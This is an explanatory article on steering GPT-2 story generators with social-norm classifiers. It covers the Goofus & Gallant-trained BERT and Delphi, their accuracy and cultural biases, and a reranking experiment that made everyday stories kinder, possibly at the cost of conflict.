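# Using classifiers of social norms to steer story generators away from harmful plots

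## Why story generators write norm-breaking plots, and where a classifier can step in

A story generator is a language model that continues a story from an opening sentence or a prompt. Such models learn from books and web pages, and they often write characters who steal, betray or kill, sometimes after innocent openings. From 2019 on, researchers tried to correct this with a second model, a normative classifier, which reads a description of behavior and labels it as following or violating social norms. Researchers use these labels to choose among the generator's candidate sentences or to change the generator itself. Because fiction relies on misbehavior, steering too strongly could leave the generator writing stories with little conflict.

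### How a language model continues a story

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only a piece of a word.) In training, as Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains, the model learns to guess the next word; in use, it generates text by sampling possible next words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on everything before it:

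P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a story begins "Maya found a wallet on the bus. She". The model might give "returned" a probability of 0.4 as the next word, "opened" 0.3 and "kept" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. The rule for turning these probabilities into a sentence is called a decoding strategy.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, so Maya always returns the wallet. Beam search looks further ahead by extending a fixed number of partial sentences at each step and keeping those with the highest total probability. Sampling picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so with the same model and opening, Maya keeps the wallet in about one story in ten.

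In stories and other open-ended writing, the most likely text isn't the best, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, a passage about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while pure sampling produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. Each time a phrase recurs, it becomes more likely to recur again. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the moral-judgment model Delphi, includes a greedy continuation of "Sandy is Louie's mother" in which all four new sentences begin "She is very proud."

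Holtzman and colleagues proposed a compromise, nucleus sampling. It draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. This excludes the tens of thousands of unlikely words that make pure sampling incoherent. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a study of how to compare machine text with human text, used thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 for continuing stories.

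Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, average the logarithms, flip the sign and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely words. Researchers often use perplexity as a rough sign of fluency. The repetitive loops of beam search have a lower perplexity than human writing, so Holtzman and colleagues argue that good generated text should come close to the human value rather than fall below it. Even a match is weak evidence of quality. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* builds junk text that matches by choosing the first 15% of the words at random and then picking the rest so that the running perplexity approaches that of human text.

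Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. After fine-tuning on a few thousand science-fiction summaries, GPT-2 continues almost anything in the style of a science-fiction summary. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) began by fine-tuning a separate copy of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million weights) on each collection of stories. For each continuation, they generated 60 tokens and kept only the first sentence. In the Delphi experiment, the generator received the first sentence of a story and wrote the next four one at a time, each based on all the sentences before it.

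### Where the norm-breaking comes from

A language model reproduces the statistics of its training text, and nothing in that process favors honest characters. Peng and colleagues attribute norm-breaking plots to the contents of that text. Web pages mix the writing of many groups whose norms differ, and some of it comes from people who break norms on purpose, such as trolls. Stories need antagonists, and they also have heroes who use violence for good ends, so even a generator confined to heroes would write a fair number of assaults. Peng and colleagues list murder, crime, suicide, racist acts and rudeness among the behavior that a model trained on such text will describe.

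*Goal-Directed Story Generation* (2021) includes a story written by a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on science-fiction plots. It opens with a tobacco company and a beetle that lives in the tobacco. Within a few sentences, the beetle has killed someone, characters have opened fire in a room, and much of the cast is captive, in restraints or under arrest. The text is barely coherent, but the model has learned what tends to happen in such plots.

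Some norm-breaking happens because the model mixes up how its characters are related. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, beam search continues "Sandy is Louie's mother" by saying that the two have been married for many years, and then has Sandy decide on a divorce. A classifier that rejects this continuation is catching a factual error as much as a moral lapse. Reductions in norm-breaking can therefore include some corrections of this kind, which take nothing of value from a story.

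### What "normative" means

Peng and colleagues define normative behavior as behavior that conforms to expected societal norms and contracts, and non-normative behavior as behavior that departs from them. Norms here are informal, unwritten rules whose violation brings punishment or exclusion, and they differ between societies and groups. The definition comes from *Learning Norms from Stories* by Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), who built the classifier that Peng's group later used.

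Both groups of researchers insist that non-normative behavior can have value, and Peng and colleagues add that it need not be immoral. "Priya wore swimming goggles to her sister's wedding" describes behavior that most guests would not expect but that harms nobody. Frazier and colleagues asked the people labeling story sentences to consider whether the behavior would be surprising or unsurprising in its context, which is a question about expectation more than about right and wrong. Peng and colleagues' examples of non-normative generated sentences include two that would not alarm a parent. In one, a man shuts and locks a door, and in the other, a man thinks himself morally superior to his family because he is rich.

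Non-normative content is easy to confuse with toxic language, which is offensive wording, as when a clerk tells a customer, "You people are vermin." Peng and colleagues treat toxic language as a subset of the non-normative, since insulting people breaks norms, but stories often describe norm-breaking in polite language. "With a warm smile, Tom pocketed the charity money and went out for a lovely dinner" would pass a filter for insults. A sentence can also contain offensive words while describing good behavior, as when a character quotes an insult in order to rebuke it.

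A sentence can express negative sentiment, meaning unhappy or unfavorable feeling, without describing norm-breaking behavior. "Ana wept all night beside her dying brother" is very sad, but Ana is doing what her society would hope for. The sentence about Tom's dinner is cheerful, yet it describes theft. To see how often sentiment and normativity differ, Peng and colleagues took 300 sentences from science-fiction summaries and 300 generated by GPT-2, then labeled them all with the normative classifier and with SentiWordNet, a dictionary of positive and negative words. The labels conflicted for 46.92% of the sentences. Some of those conflicts must be errors, since both sets of labels came from automatic tools, but the rate is high enough to make sentiment a poor substitute for normativity.

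### Three collections of stories

The experiments use three bodies of text, which likely differ a good deal in how much wrongdoing they contain.

ROCStories is a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues paid 932 online workers to write the stories and approved 49,255. They wanted realistic stories with a clear beginning and end and something happening in between, and they limited each sentence to 70 characters. The stories did not have to be dramatic. The instructions listed a story about a puppy and a kitten playing basketball as unacceptable, and the same story about Bill and Sam as acceptable. Mild wrongdoing was allowed. In one of the model examples, a schoolgirl named Miley cheats in an exam, hides it from her parents, and is grounded for a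 month. A further release of about 53,000 stories, which *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) mentions, probably explains why later papers give different totals.

The much older and stranger *Plotto* is a handbook for fiction writers by the American writer William Wallace Cook. It gives plots as numbered fragments, with letters for the characters. Cook (1928) bases the whole method on one law: "Purpose, expressed or implied, opposing Obstacle, expressed or implied, yields Conflict." He sorts conflicts into love and courtship, married life, and enterprise. Enterprise has fifteen subgroups, including Transgression, Revenge, Craftiness, Helpfulness, Idealism and Obligation.

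Each fragment refers to others that can come before or after it. *dAIrector* (Eger and Mathewson, 2018), a system that suggests scenes to improvising actors, turned these references into a graph, so that a program can make a plot by walking from fragment to fragment. Frazier and colleagues used software from that project to extract 1,462 plot points, then removed the overtly racist and misogynistic ones and kept 900. In one of those kept, a man learns that his friend is accused of a crime and sets out to prove the friend innocent. In another, a man deep in debt forges a friend's name to save himself.

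The third collection contains 2,276 science-fiction plot summaries, which Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2019) gathered from a fan site for *Story Realization*. Each summary covers one television episode, and the average length is 89.23 sentences. The episodes come from eleven shows, including *Doctor Who*, *Futurama* and *The X-Files*. The summaries describe actions briefly and from a distance, and they are full of aliens, spaceships and laser weapons, which everyday stories lack.

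Peng and colleagues had people label continuations from generators fine-tuned on each collection, with neutral sentences counting as normative. The raters found non-normative behavior in about 73% of continuations from the *Plotto* generator, 58% from the ROCStories generator and 27% from the science-fiction generator. (The classifier's counts were six to nine percentage points higher.) Surprisingly, the rate for ROCStories was about twice the rate for science fiction, even though ROCStories covers things like jogging and school tests, while the science-fiction collection includes laser battles. Peng and colleagues themselves describe ROCStories as mundane and usually without strong normative connotations. The gap may be partly because the science-fiction episode summaries contain a lot of traveling, reporting and discovering between the battles. It may also be partly noise, since the ROCStories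 and *Plotto* figures each rest on about fifty sentences. Either way, a collection's subject matter is a poor guide to how often its generator will produce non-normative behavior.

### Two places to intervene

A classifier can act after the generator has written something, or it can act on the generator.

In the first case, called reranking, the generator produces several candidate continuations, the classifier scores them, and the program keeps the best. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and users can switch the classifier off to restore the original behavior. But reranking can only choose among the candidates the generator produces. Suppose the *Plotto* generator writes five candidates, each with an independent 73% chance of breaking a norm. All five will break one about one time in five (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21), and the program will then have to keep a norm-breaking sentence. For the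 science-fiction generator, the same calculation gives less than one time in 700. Real candidates share an opening and tend to resemble one another, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

In the second case, the classifier's labels help train the generator. The generator writes a continuation, the classifier labels it, and labeling it norm-breaking increases the penalty used to update the weights. Peng and colleagues compare this to teaching a language model to censor itself. Once training is over, the generator can run without the classifier. But the training affects every story the generator writes, including those that need a thief, and any mistake the classifier makes consistently can end up in the weights.

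Most story generation today uses neither method. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of 68 papers, found that work on generation relies almost entirely on prompting, which means telling a large general-purpose model what to write. It found no established method of training a model specifically for stories. The classifier experiments therefore mostly use GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. They are worth studying because they isolate the effect of steering, which prompting a commercial chatbot does not.

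Whether either kind of steering can preserve the story depends on how closely conflict is tied to wrongdoing. Cook's law requires an obstacle, which need not be a crime. His first illustration is a man in love with a woman whose father does not favor him, and in one of the model stories for ROCStories, a hurricane washes away a family's beach house. A generator could in principle stop writing murders and still write plots like these. But Cook also devoted whole subgroups to transgression and revenge, and a classifier that labels one sentence at a time cannot distinguish a gratuitous theft from one that the plot depends on. Can it reduce harmful plots without removing the conflict that stories need?

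## How the classifiers are trained and how well they read story sentences

Steering relies on the classifier's labels, so a wrong label can push a story in the wrong direction. The main experiments use two classifiers. One was trained on a few hundred sentences from a children's comic, and the other, Delphi, was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Each scores above 90% on new text of the kind it was trained on, but story sentences are harder to classify.

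### Learning norms from a comic

*Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situation, where Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The boy's name therefore labels each example, which researchers usually have to pay people to do. Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because the manners the comic teaches have changed considerably since it began in the 1940s. This gave them 1,387 sentences.

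The researchers replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model couldn't just learn that "Goofus" means bad. A caption such as "Goofus leaves his wet towel on the floor" would become "He leaves his wet towel on the floor", labeled non-normative. They used half of the sentences for training and the other half for testing.

The best of their models was BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of guessing the next word. BERT turns the sentence into a list of numbers that summarizes it. A final layer converts these numbers into one score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities:

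P(non-normative) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here s₁ is the score for non-normative and s₂ the score for normative. If the sentence about the *Plotto* character who is deep in debt and forges a friend's name scored 2.0 for non-normative and 0.5 for normative, the probability of non-normative would be 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%, and the classifier would label the sentence non-normative. During training, the weights change slightly whenever the predicted probability differs from the correct label. BERT did best after six passes through the training sentences.

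BERT correctly labeled 90.8% of the sentences in the held-out half of the comic. XLNet, a similar model from 2019, scored 84.6%, and two older kinds of neural network scored 68.7% and 75.4%. Without training on the comic, BERT scored 61.4%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, so it learned most of this skill from about 700 sentences.

Twenty people who labeled sentences from the comic matched its labels only 81.8% of the time. But BERT had an advantage because it was trained on hundreds of examples of behavior the comic presents as good or bad, while the people were asked whether the behavior was surprising in its context.

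Even on new captions from the same comic, the classifier may also do considerably worse than 90.8%. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, trained BERT on the comic again. It reached 94.05% with 832 training sentences from the whole collection, but only 72.90% with 655 training sentences from strips that had usable pictures. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the drop, since Frazier's group got 90.8% with a set of nearly the same size. Perhaps the captions of the newer strips make less sense without the drawings, but adding the drawings raised accuracy only to 76.77%.

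### Testing the comic's lessons on *Plotto* and science fiction

Frazier and colleagues started with a comic because they wanted a classifier that works on stories nobody has labeled. Using a classifier on a kind of text it was not trained on is called zero-shot transfer. To measure how well their classifiers transferred, they had five US-based workers label each of 900 plot points from *Plotto* and 800 events from science-fiction summaries. They tested the comic-trained classifiers on these items, then trained them further on each collection and tested them again.

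| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 74.5% | 62.8% |
| BERT, trained on the comic only | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained on the comic only | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, trained further on the collection | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, trained further on the collection | 83.8% | 83.9% |

The first row follows from other figures that Frazier and colleagues report. For BERT's zero-shot test on *Plotto*, they give a precision of 0.494 and a recall of 0.535. Precision is the share of the items BERT assigned to a class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the class that BERT found. Let p be the share of test items that belong to this class. Then

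- items that BERT missed: (1 − 0.535) × p = 0.465p
- items that BERT wrongly included: 0.535p × (0.506 / 0.494) = 0.548p
- all errors: 1.013p = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259

so p is about 0.256. Roughly 26% of the items fall in one class and 74% in the other. In fact, the reported figures fit a test set of 278 plot points with 71 in the smaller class. A program that gave every item the more common label would get 207 right. BERT got 206.

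BERT was still doing more than guessing. It found 38 of the 71 items in the smaller class, while a constant guess would find none. The Matthews correlation coefficient gives credit for this. It is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for labels that carry no information. With TP for items correctly placed in the class, TN for items correctly left out, FP for those wrongly included and FN for those missed, it comes to

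(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
= (38 × 168 − 39 × 33) / √(77 × 71 × 207 × 201) ≈ 0.338

That is a real signal, but a weak one.

For science fiction, the larger class contains 140 of 223 items, so always guessing that class would be 62.8% accurate. BERT beat this constant guess by five items and XLNet beat it by 23. BERT was less accurate than on *Plotto*, but its correlation was slightly higher, at 0.381, because the labels were more evenly divided. XLNet did best on science fiction but scored 20 percentage points below a constant guess on *Plotto*. Someone with an unlabeled collection of stories could not have known which model to trust.

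Frazier and colleagues treat Gallant's label as the positive one, so precision and recall probably describe the normative class. If so, most of the *Plotto* items break norms and most of the science-fiction items don't, which fits what people found in text from generators fine-tuned on the two collections. On this reading, zero-shot BERT caught 71 of the 83 norm-breaking events in science fiction but also flagged 66 of the 140 harmless ones, so a story generator that used it as a filter would discard almost half of its harmless sentences.

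Further training on the collection reduced the number of norm-breaking plot points in *Plotto* that BERT mislabeled as normative from 39 to 13. However, BERT still mislabeled 32 of the 71 normative plot points as norm-breaking, one fewer than before.

All of these tests were easier than real use would be. For *Plotto*, the researchers kept only the 555 of 900 items on which at least four of the five workers agreed. For science fiction, they kept only the 445 of 800 items on which all the workers agreed. Workers could disagree about a sentence such as "Lena read her brother's diary to find out why he had stopped eating," and stories are full of such sentences. The researchers had also picked out the science-fiction events by hand and divided sentences that mixed good and bad behavior, whereas a generator's sentences do not come already divided.

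### Reading sentences that a machine wrote

For steering, the classifier has to classify generated text, which can be stranger than the text in books, so Peng and colleagues tested it on continuations from their fine-tuned GPT-2 models. They first trained the comic-trained classifier further on *Plotto* and science fiction. Then 70 online workers labeled the generated sentences, with at least three workers for each, and the majority label counted as correct.

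The classifier agreed with the workers on 81.25% of the *Plotto* continuations and 82.11% of the science-fiction ones. On sentences from the original collections, it scored 89.67% and 87.51%, respectively. Peng and colleagues conclude that the switch to generated text does little harm. The *Plotto* figure comes from only 100 sentences, so chance could move it by about eight points either way, and the drop may not be real.

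The labels are uneven here too. In the count given earlier, about 73% of the generators' continuations broke norms for *Plotto* and 27% for science fiction. If the sentences in this check broke norms at the same rates, always guessing the more common label would agree with the workers about 73% of the time in both cases, and the classifier would do only eight or nine percentage points better.

The comic-trained classifier did so poorly on ROCStories that Peng and colleagues gave up on transfer. They collected their own labels and trained a new BERT classifier, which agreed with the workers on 90.57% of continuations. The first classifier's failure is odd, because ROCStories and the comic are both about everyday life, while *Plotto* and the science-fiction shows are not. This may be because every sentence in the comic illustrates either good or bad behavior. Neither label fits a sentence like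 "Dan went for a jog", and ROCStories has many such sentences.

Both research groups also list as a weakness that the classifier reads one sentence at a time. "She took the money from the drawer" describes a theft if she was in a stranger's house in the previous sentence, but an ordinary errand if she was in her own kitchen. Peng and colleagues note that a sentence can look normative on its own but break a norm in the context of the story, in which case the generator may keep producing it.

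A ready-made sentiment classifier would take less work, but sentiment and normativity labels conflicted for 46.92% of sentences in Peng's comparison, which is close to chance. Two unrelated labelings that each split the sentences evenly would conflict for 50%. Sentiment does slightly better on the comic, where Al Nahian and colleagues found that a standard sentiment model matched the normativity labels 62.46% of the time, against 94.05% for BERT trained on the comic.

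### Delphi

To gather as many judgments as they could, the researchers who built Delphi merged several existing collections in which online workers had judged everyday behavior. They called the resulting training set the Commonsense Norm Bank. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, most of it comes from Social Chemistry, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. Those situations came from an advice column, two Reddit forums and ROCStories. Delphi has therefore learned from judgments about the same kind of story it later helps to choose.

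Each rule splits into an action, such as "run the blender at 5am", and a judgment, such as "it's rude". Delphi receives the action and learns to produce the judgment. A second source, Moral Stories, describes actions along with their context. In one example, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags because he failed a big test and wants to work off his frustration, and the judgment is that this is fine. Two smaller sources cover clear-cut moral cases and offensive posts on social media.

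The total of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate judgments, because the researchers entered many of them in several wordings. Moral Stories contains 12,000 stories, each with one moral and one immoral action. Each action is phrased in six ways, with more or less background and as a statement or a question, which produces 144,000 entries.

Delphi is also much larger than the comic classifier. It builds on an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5 that had already been trained on commonsense questions. Judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing something about electricity as well as norms.

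Delphi classes a description of behavior as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual) and produces a short phrase such as "it's rude". Dan's jog can be classed as discretionary.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reports that Delphi agrees with crowdworkers on 92.8% of held-out items. This seems to be the average of two results in the earlier paper, where three workers per item judged whether Delphi's phrase was plausible. They accepted 91.2% of its phrases about described behavior and 94.3% of its answers to statements such as "women cannot be scientists". Giving a plausible answer is easier than picking the right class out of three, a test on which Delphi scored 80.4% and always guessing the most common class would have scored 40.6%.

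About two-thirds of the three-way classifier's errors confuse what is good with what is merely permitted. When the researchers merged these two classes, positive and discretionary, accuracy rose to 93.5%, compared with 66.1% for always guessing the same class. These errors matter little to a program designed only to avoid wrongdoing, but they matter to one that ranks sentences by how kind they are.

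GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 79.5% without being given any examples. It is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would score.

Delphi's main strength is its use of context. It labels "killing a bear" wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It labels driving a friend to the airport good, but not in a stolen car. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the older GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt. When added context made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

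This skill depends more on the kind of training examples than on their number. A smaller version of the model trained only on the simplest situations, such as "speaking", reached 87.1%. Another, trained on a set one-seventh as large that also included situations like "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7%.

### Where Delphi goes wrong

Context can also cause errors in Delphi's judgments. It labels "performing genocide" as wrong, but as "okay" when "if it creates jobs" is added. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* attributes such errors to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. Delphi also labels torturing a cat in secret as "cruel", but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as "okay". These errors are worrying for fiction because villains tend to have reasons for what they do. A classifier that would block a sentence about a general burning down a village might allow it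 if he did so "to bring lasting peace".

Other errors look arbitrary. Delphi labels practicing the drums as fine at 12:15 in the afternoon but rude at 12:30. It classifies some idioms correctly, including riding on someone's coattails, but it labels "being all eyes and ears" as bad and telling someone to "break a leg" as rude. A friend saying "break a leg" to an actor would therefore count against a story.

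Jiang and colleagues tried to correct the worst cases with explicit rules. Their hybrid system collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation's separate parts and on reworded versions of it. It adds verdicts from ten moral principles, such as not killing and not deceiving, and looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", the verdict on genocide alone helps to outweigh the reassuring phrase "for greater good". The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult, morally charged questions from Delphi's public website, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary items.

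### Naming the norm at stake

The comic-trained classifier gives the same label to cutting in line and to murder. Delphi's phrases are more specific, but they don't identify the principle behind a judgment. Al Nahian and colleagues added such principles to the *Goofus & Gallant* corpus, along with 819 pictures from the strips. They chose 27 principles and matched each illustrated action with the two that fit it best. For example, Gallant's decision to study before watching TV upholds the principles of being responsible and being compliant.

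The researchers first asked 150 online workers to label 400 of the strips, but the workers often chose different principles for the same act. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, about each strip five times. Human reviewers checked 100 strips and accepted at least one of GPT-4o's two principles in 93% of cases, but both in only 61%.

A BERT classifier trained on these labels named the best-fitting principle 52.9% of the time, and one of the two 74.84% of the time. Its input included whether the action followed or violated a norm, which made the task easier. This accuracy is too low for reliable steering, but a better classifier could let a storyteller include rude or irresponsible characters while keeping out cruelty.

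The classifiers struggle with sentences that describe both right and wrong behavior, which no single label fits. In one strip, a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken his camera, and apologizes. Breaking the camera was wrong, but admitting it was right. Many stories have plots that depend on a confession like this one.

### Whose norms these are

The comic teaches what an American magazine wanted children to learn between 1995 and 2017. The people who labeled *Plotto* also lived in the United States, and they judged its 1928 plots by the expectations of about 90 years later. Frazier and colleagues asked the workers to judge science fiction by the norms of its fictional universe, so that ordinary behavior on a spaceship wouldn't count as strange, but a classifier trained only on the comic gets no such instruction.

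Delphi's training judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. It has learned a little about norms elsewhere, and labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. The classifier could therefore pass a scene in a story set in Colombo that local readers would find disgusting.

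The data also contains prejudice. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. For groups defined by wealth or class, the rate was about 6%. This is partly because such a statement can describe either how the world is or how it ought to be. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Further training on questions from Delphi's users, many of them about race or gender, roughly halved the original rate.

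*Can Machines Learn Morality?* says that Delphi predicts what people judge to be wrong but doesn't establish what is wrong. The paper gives the example of smoking indoors, which was once normal in much of the world. A classifier trained on judgments from that time would presumably have allowed characters to smoke indoors.

The training method would work with other norms. Frazier and colleagues suggest retraining their models on labeled stories from other cultures. They also warn that anyone could swap the two labels and get a classifier that labels Goofus's behavior as acceptable.

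## Choosing the most prosocial continuation while the story is written

The Delphi paper tested reranking on everyday stories. Raters found the reranked stories kinder and the outcomes better for the characters, and rated the language about as highly as without reranking. Some of the improvement may reflect the characters' good luck more than their good behavior.

### One sentence at a time

The generator was GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million weights, fine-tuned on ROCStories. As *Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes it, the procedure has six steps:

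1. Give the generator the first sentence of a story.
2. Generate five candidates for the next sentence.
3. Attach each candidate to the story so far and run Delphi on the combined text, which gives probabilities for positive, neutral and negative.
4. Subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get the candidate's score.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest score. If several score above 0.999, pick one of those at random, which preserves some variety.
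6. Add the chosen sentence to the story and go back to step 2, until the story has five sentences.

Suppose a story begins "Maya found a wallet on the bus", and three of the candidates get these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gave it to the driver. | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| She opened it and found an old photo. | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
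| She kept the cash. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | −0.94 |

The program keeps the first candidate. The second is just as harmless, and many writers would prefer it because it makes the reader curious, but a neutral sentence scores near zero and loses to any clearly kind one. The rule therefore pushes every sentence toward kindness as well as keeping out wrongdoing. A milder rule would discard only the candidates whose probability of being negative exceeds some limit, then keep the one with the highest probability under the generator.

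Unlike the comic-trained classifier, Delphi takes the whole story so far as input. A theft in the opening may therefore lower all five scores, but the program only compares the candidates with one another. It can still choose a sentence in which the thief makes amends over one in which he steals again.

The researchers chose a continuation after every sentence, instead of picking the best of several complete stories, so that the generator would build each new sentence on a more acceptable premise. This takes a lot of compute for such short stories, because each one requires 20 runs of Delphi, which is about 14 times the size of the generator it steers.

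### The test against three other methods

Each method continued 100 opening sentences from ROCStories. Two of the comparison methods, greedy decoding and beam search, used no classifier. The third was a reranker that replaced Delphi with a standard sentiment classifier, on the theory that cheerful stories might also be more moral. The comparison with this reranker is the most informative because only the scorer differs. A reranker that picked among the five candidates at random would have shown how much of the gain over greedy decoding and beam search came from the scoring.

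Three people rated each story on four concerns from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people's moral judgments respond to: care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, and sanctity versus degradation. They were not asked directly whether the story was morally acceptable. They also rated the quality of its language and its impact, meaning whether its characters end up better or worse off. In the table, higher scores are better, and a dagger marks scores that did not differ significantly from Delphi's.

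| | Delphi | Sentiment | Beam search | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51.3 | 39.3 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 28.7 | 31.0† | 28.7 |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0† | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Sanctity | 43.7 | 39.0† | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Impact | 64.2 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Language | 63.6 | 64.2† | 63.7† | 55.0 |

In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi outperformed the strongest baselines by 12.1% to 30.5% in relative terms. On care, Delphi scored 12.0 points above the sentiment reranker's 39.3, a gain of 30.5%. On sanctity, it scored 4.7 points higher, a gain of 12.1% over 39.0. The gains over the best alternative were 14.7% for loyalty, 17.1% for fairness and 25.9% for impact.

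Only the gains on care and impact were statistically significant against the best alternative. The 12.1% at the bottom of the range could be due to chance, as could the gains on loyalty and fairness. The tests may also somewhat overstate significance because they count 300 ratings of only 100 stories. Three people rating the same story tend to agree, so these ratings contain less information than ratings of 300 different stories would.

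The results are good evidence that Delphi made the stories gentler and their endings happier, and weaker evidence that it made the characters fairer or more loyal. Since nobody counted norm-breaking acts, we don't know how many thefts or betrayals the reranker removed.

An earlier experiment came closer to measuring that. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave a language model a norm, a situation and a character's goal. The model had to write an action that would achieve the goal while following the norm or, in half of the cases, breaking it. The researchers generated ten candidates for each case and kept the one that a classifier rated most likely to follow or break the norm as requested. Human raters' scores for whether the action did so rose from 0.66 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for coherence (0.97 to 0.96) and for achieving the goal (0.81 to 0.82) barely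 changed.

Selection raised the score from 0.69 to 0.86 for norm-following actions and from 0.62 to 0.80 for norm-breaking ones. A storyteller could therefore use the same method to keep a hero honest and a villain dishonest, provided that the program could identify which character each sentence was about. This classifier's task was easier than Delphi's, however, because its input included the relevant norm. On unfamiliar norms, it labeled 84% of actions correctly when given only the action and 92% when also given the norm.

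### Did the language get worse?

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi improved the stories without sacrificing language quality. The average score supports this, but it combines grammar, fluency, story flow and interestingness. The published results don't report these separately, so the average might not show whether the plots became duller.

Delphi's language score was 0.6 points below the sentiment reranker's. If only interestingness had changed, it would have fallen by 2.4 points, since it makes up a quarter of the score. If grammar, fluency and flow had each risen by 3 points, interestingness could have fallen by 11.4 points and produced the same average:

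(3 + 3 + 3 − 11.4) / 4 = −0.6

There is no evidence that this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

The test was also too small to detect a modest loss. Greedy decoding scored 8.6 points below Delphi on language, and even that gap was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so a true gap half as large would probably have gone undetected.

The published examples suggest that choosing the most prosocial continuation may remove conflict from a story. In one, a boy called Javier notices children playing handball near his house. In the Delphi version, he asks his parents whether he can play, they say yes, he and his friends play for hours, and his parents are proud. He meets no obstacles. In the sentiment version, the children are very competitive, Javier is always the best, and he is happy to have made them jealous. Jiang and colleagues reasonably prefer to avoid the gloating,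 but this is the only one of the four stories with any friction between the characters. A handful of examples chosen by the researchers can't show how often this happens.

Interestingness is hard to measure even when researchers report it separately. Deering and Penn (2025), in *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking*, dropped it from their study, partly because earlier work suggested that raters misunderstand the term. They had 64 people read three stories written from the same outline and rank them by how likely they would be to buy each one. Having readers rank the Delphi stories this way would better test whether kindness made the stories dull.

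A reranker could also score quality directly and add that score to the moral score. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (2020), a ranking model picked one continuation from a set of samples, and workers found its picks acceptable much more often than the samples as a whole.

Automatic judgments of story quality can be unreliable. Deering and Penn scored candidate passages in three ways, using small Llama 2 models from 2023. They asked the model a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "yes", asked it for a rating from 1 to 5, or trained it on human ratings. Readers' ratings of the finished stories did not differ significantly between the methods. Even the trained scorer agreed only weakly with people, with a rank correlation of 0.33 for how engaging a story is and 0.30 for coherence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A larger,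 more recent model might do better, but a quality score this weak would penalize a dull story only slightly.

### Good behavior and good luck

Another published example begins with Craig, who always used to go and play darts. In both the Delphi version and the beam search version, he is a very good player and decides to enter a tournament. He wins in the Delphi version and now practices every day, while in the beam search version he loses all his matches and gives up darts.

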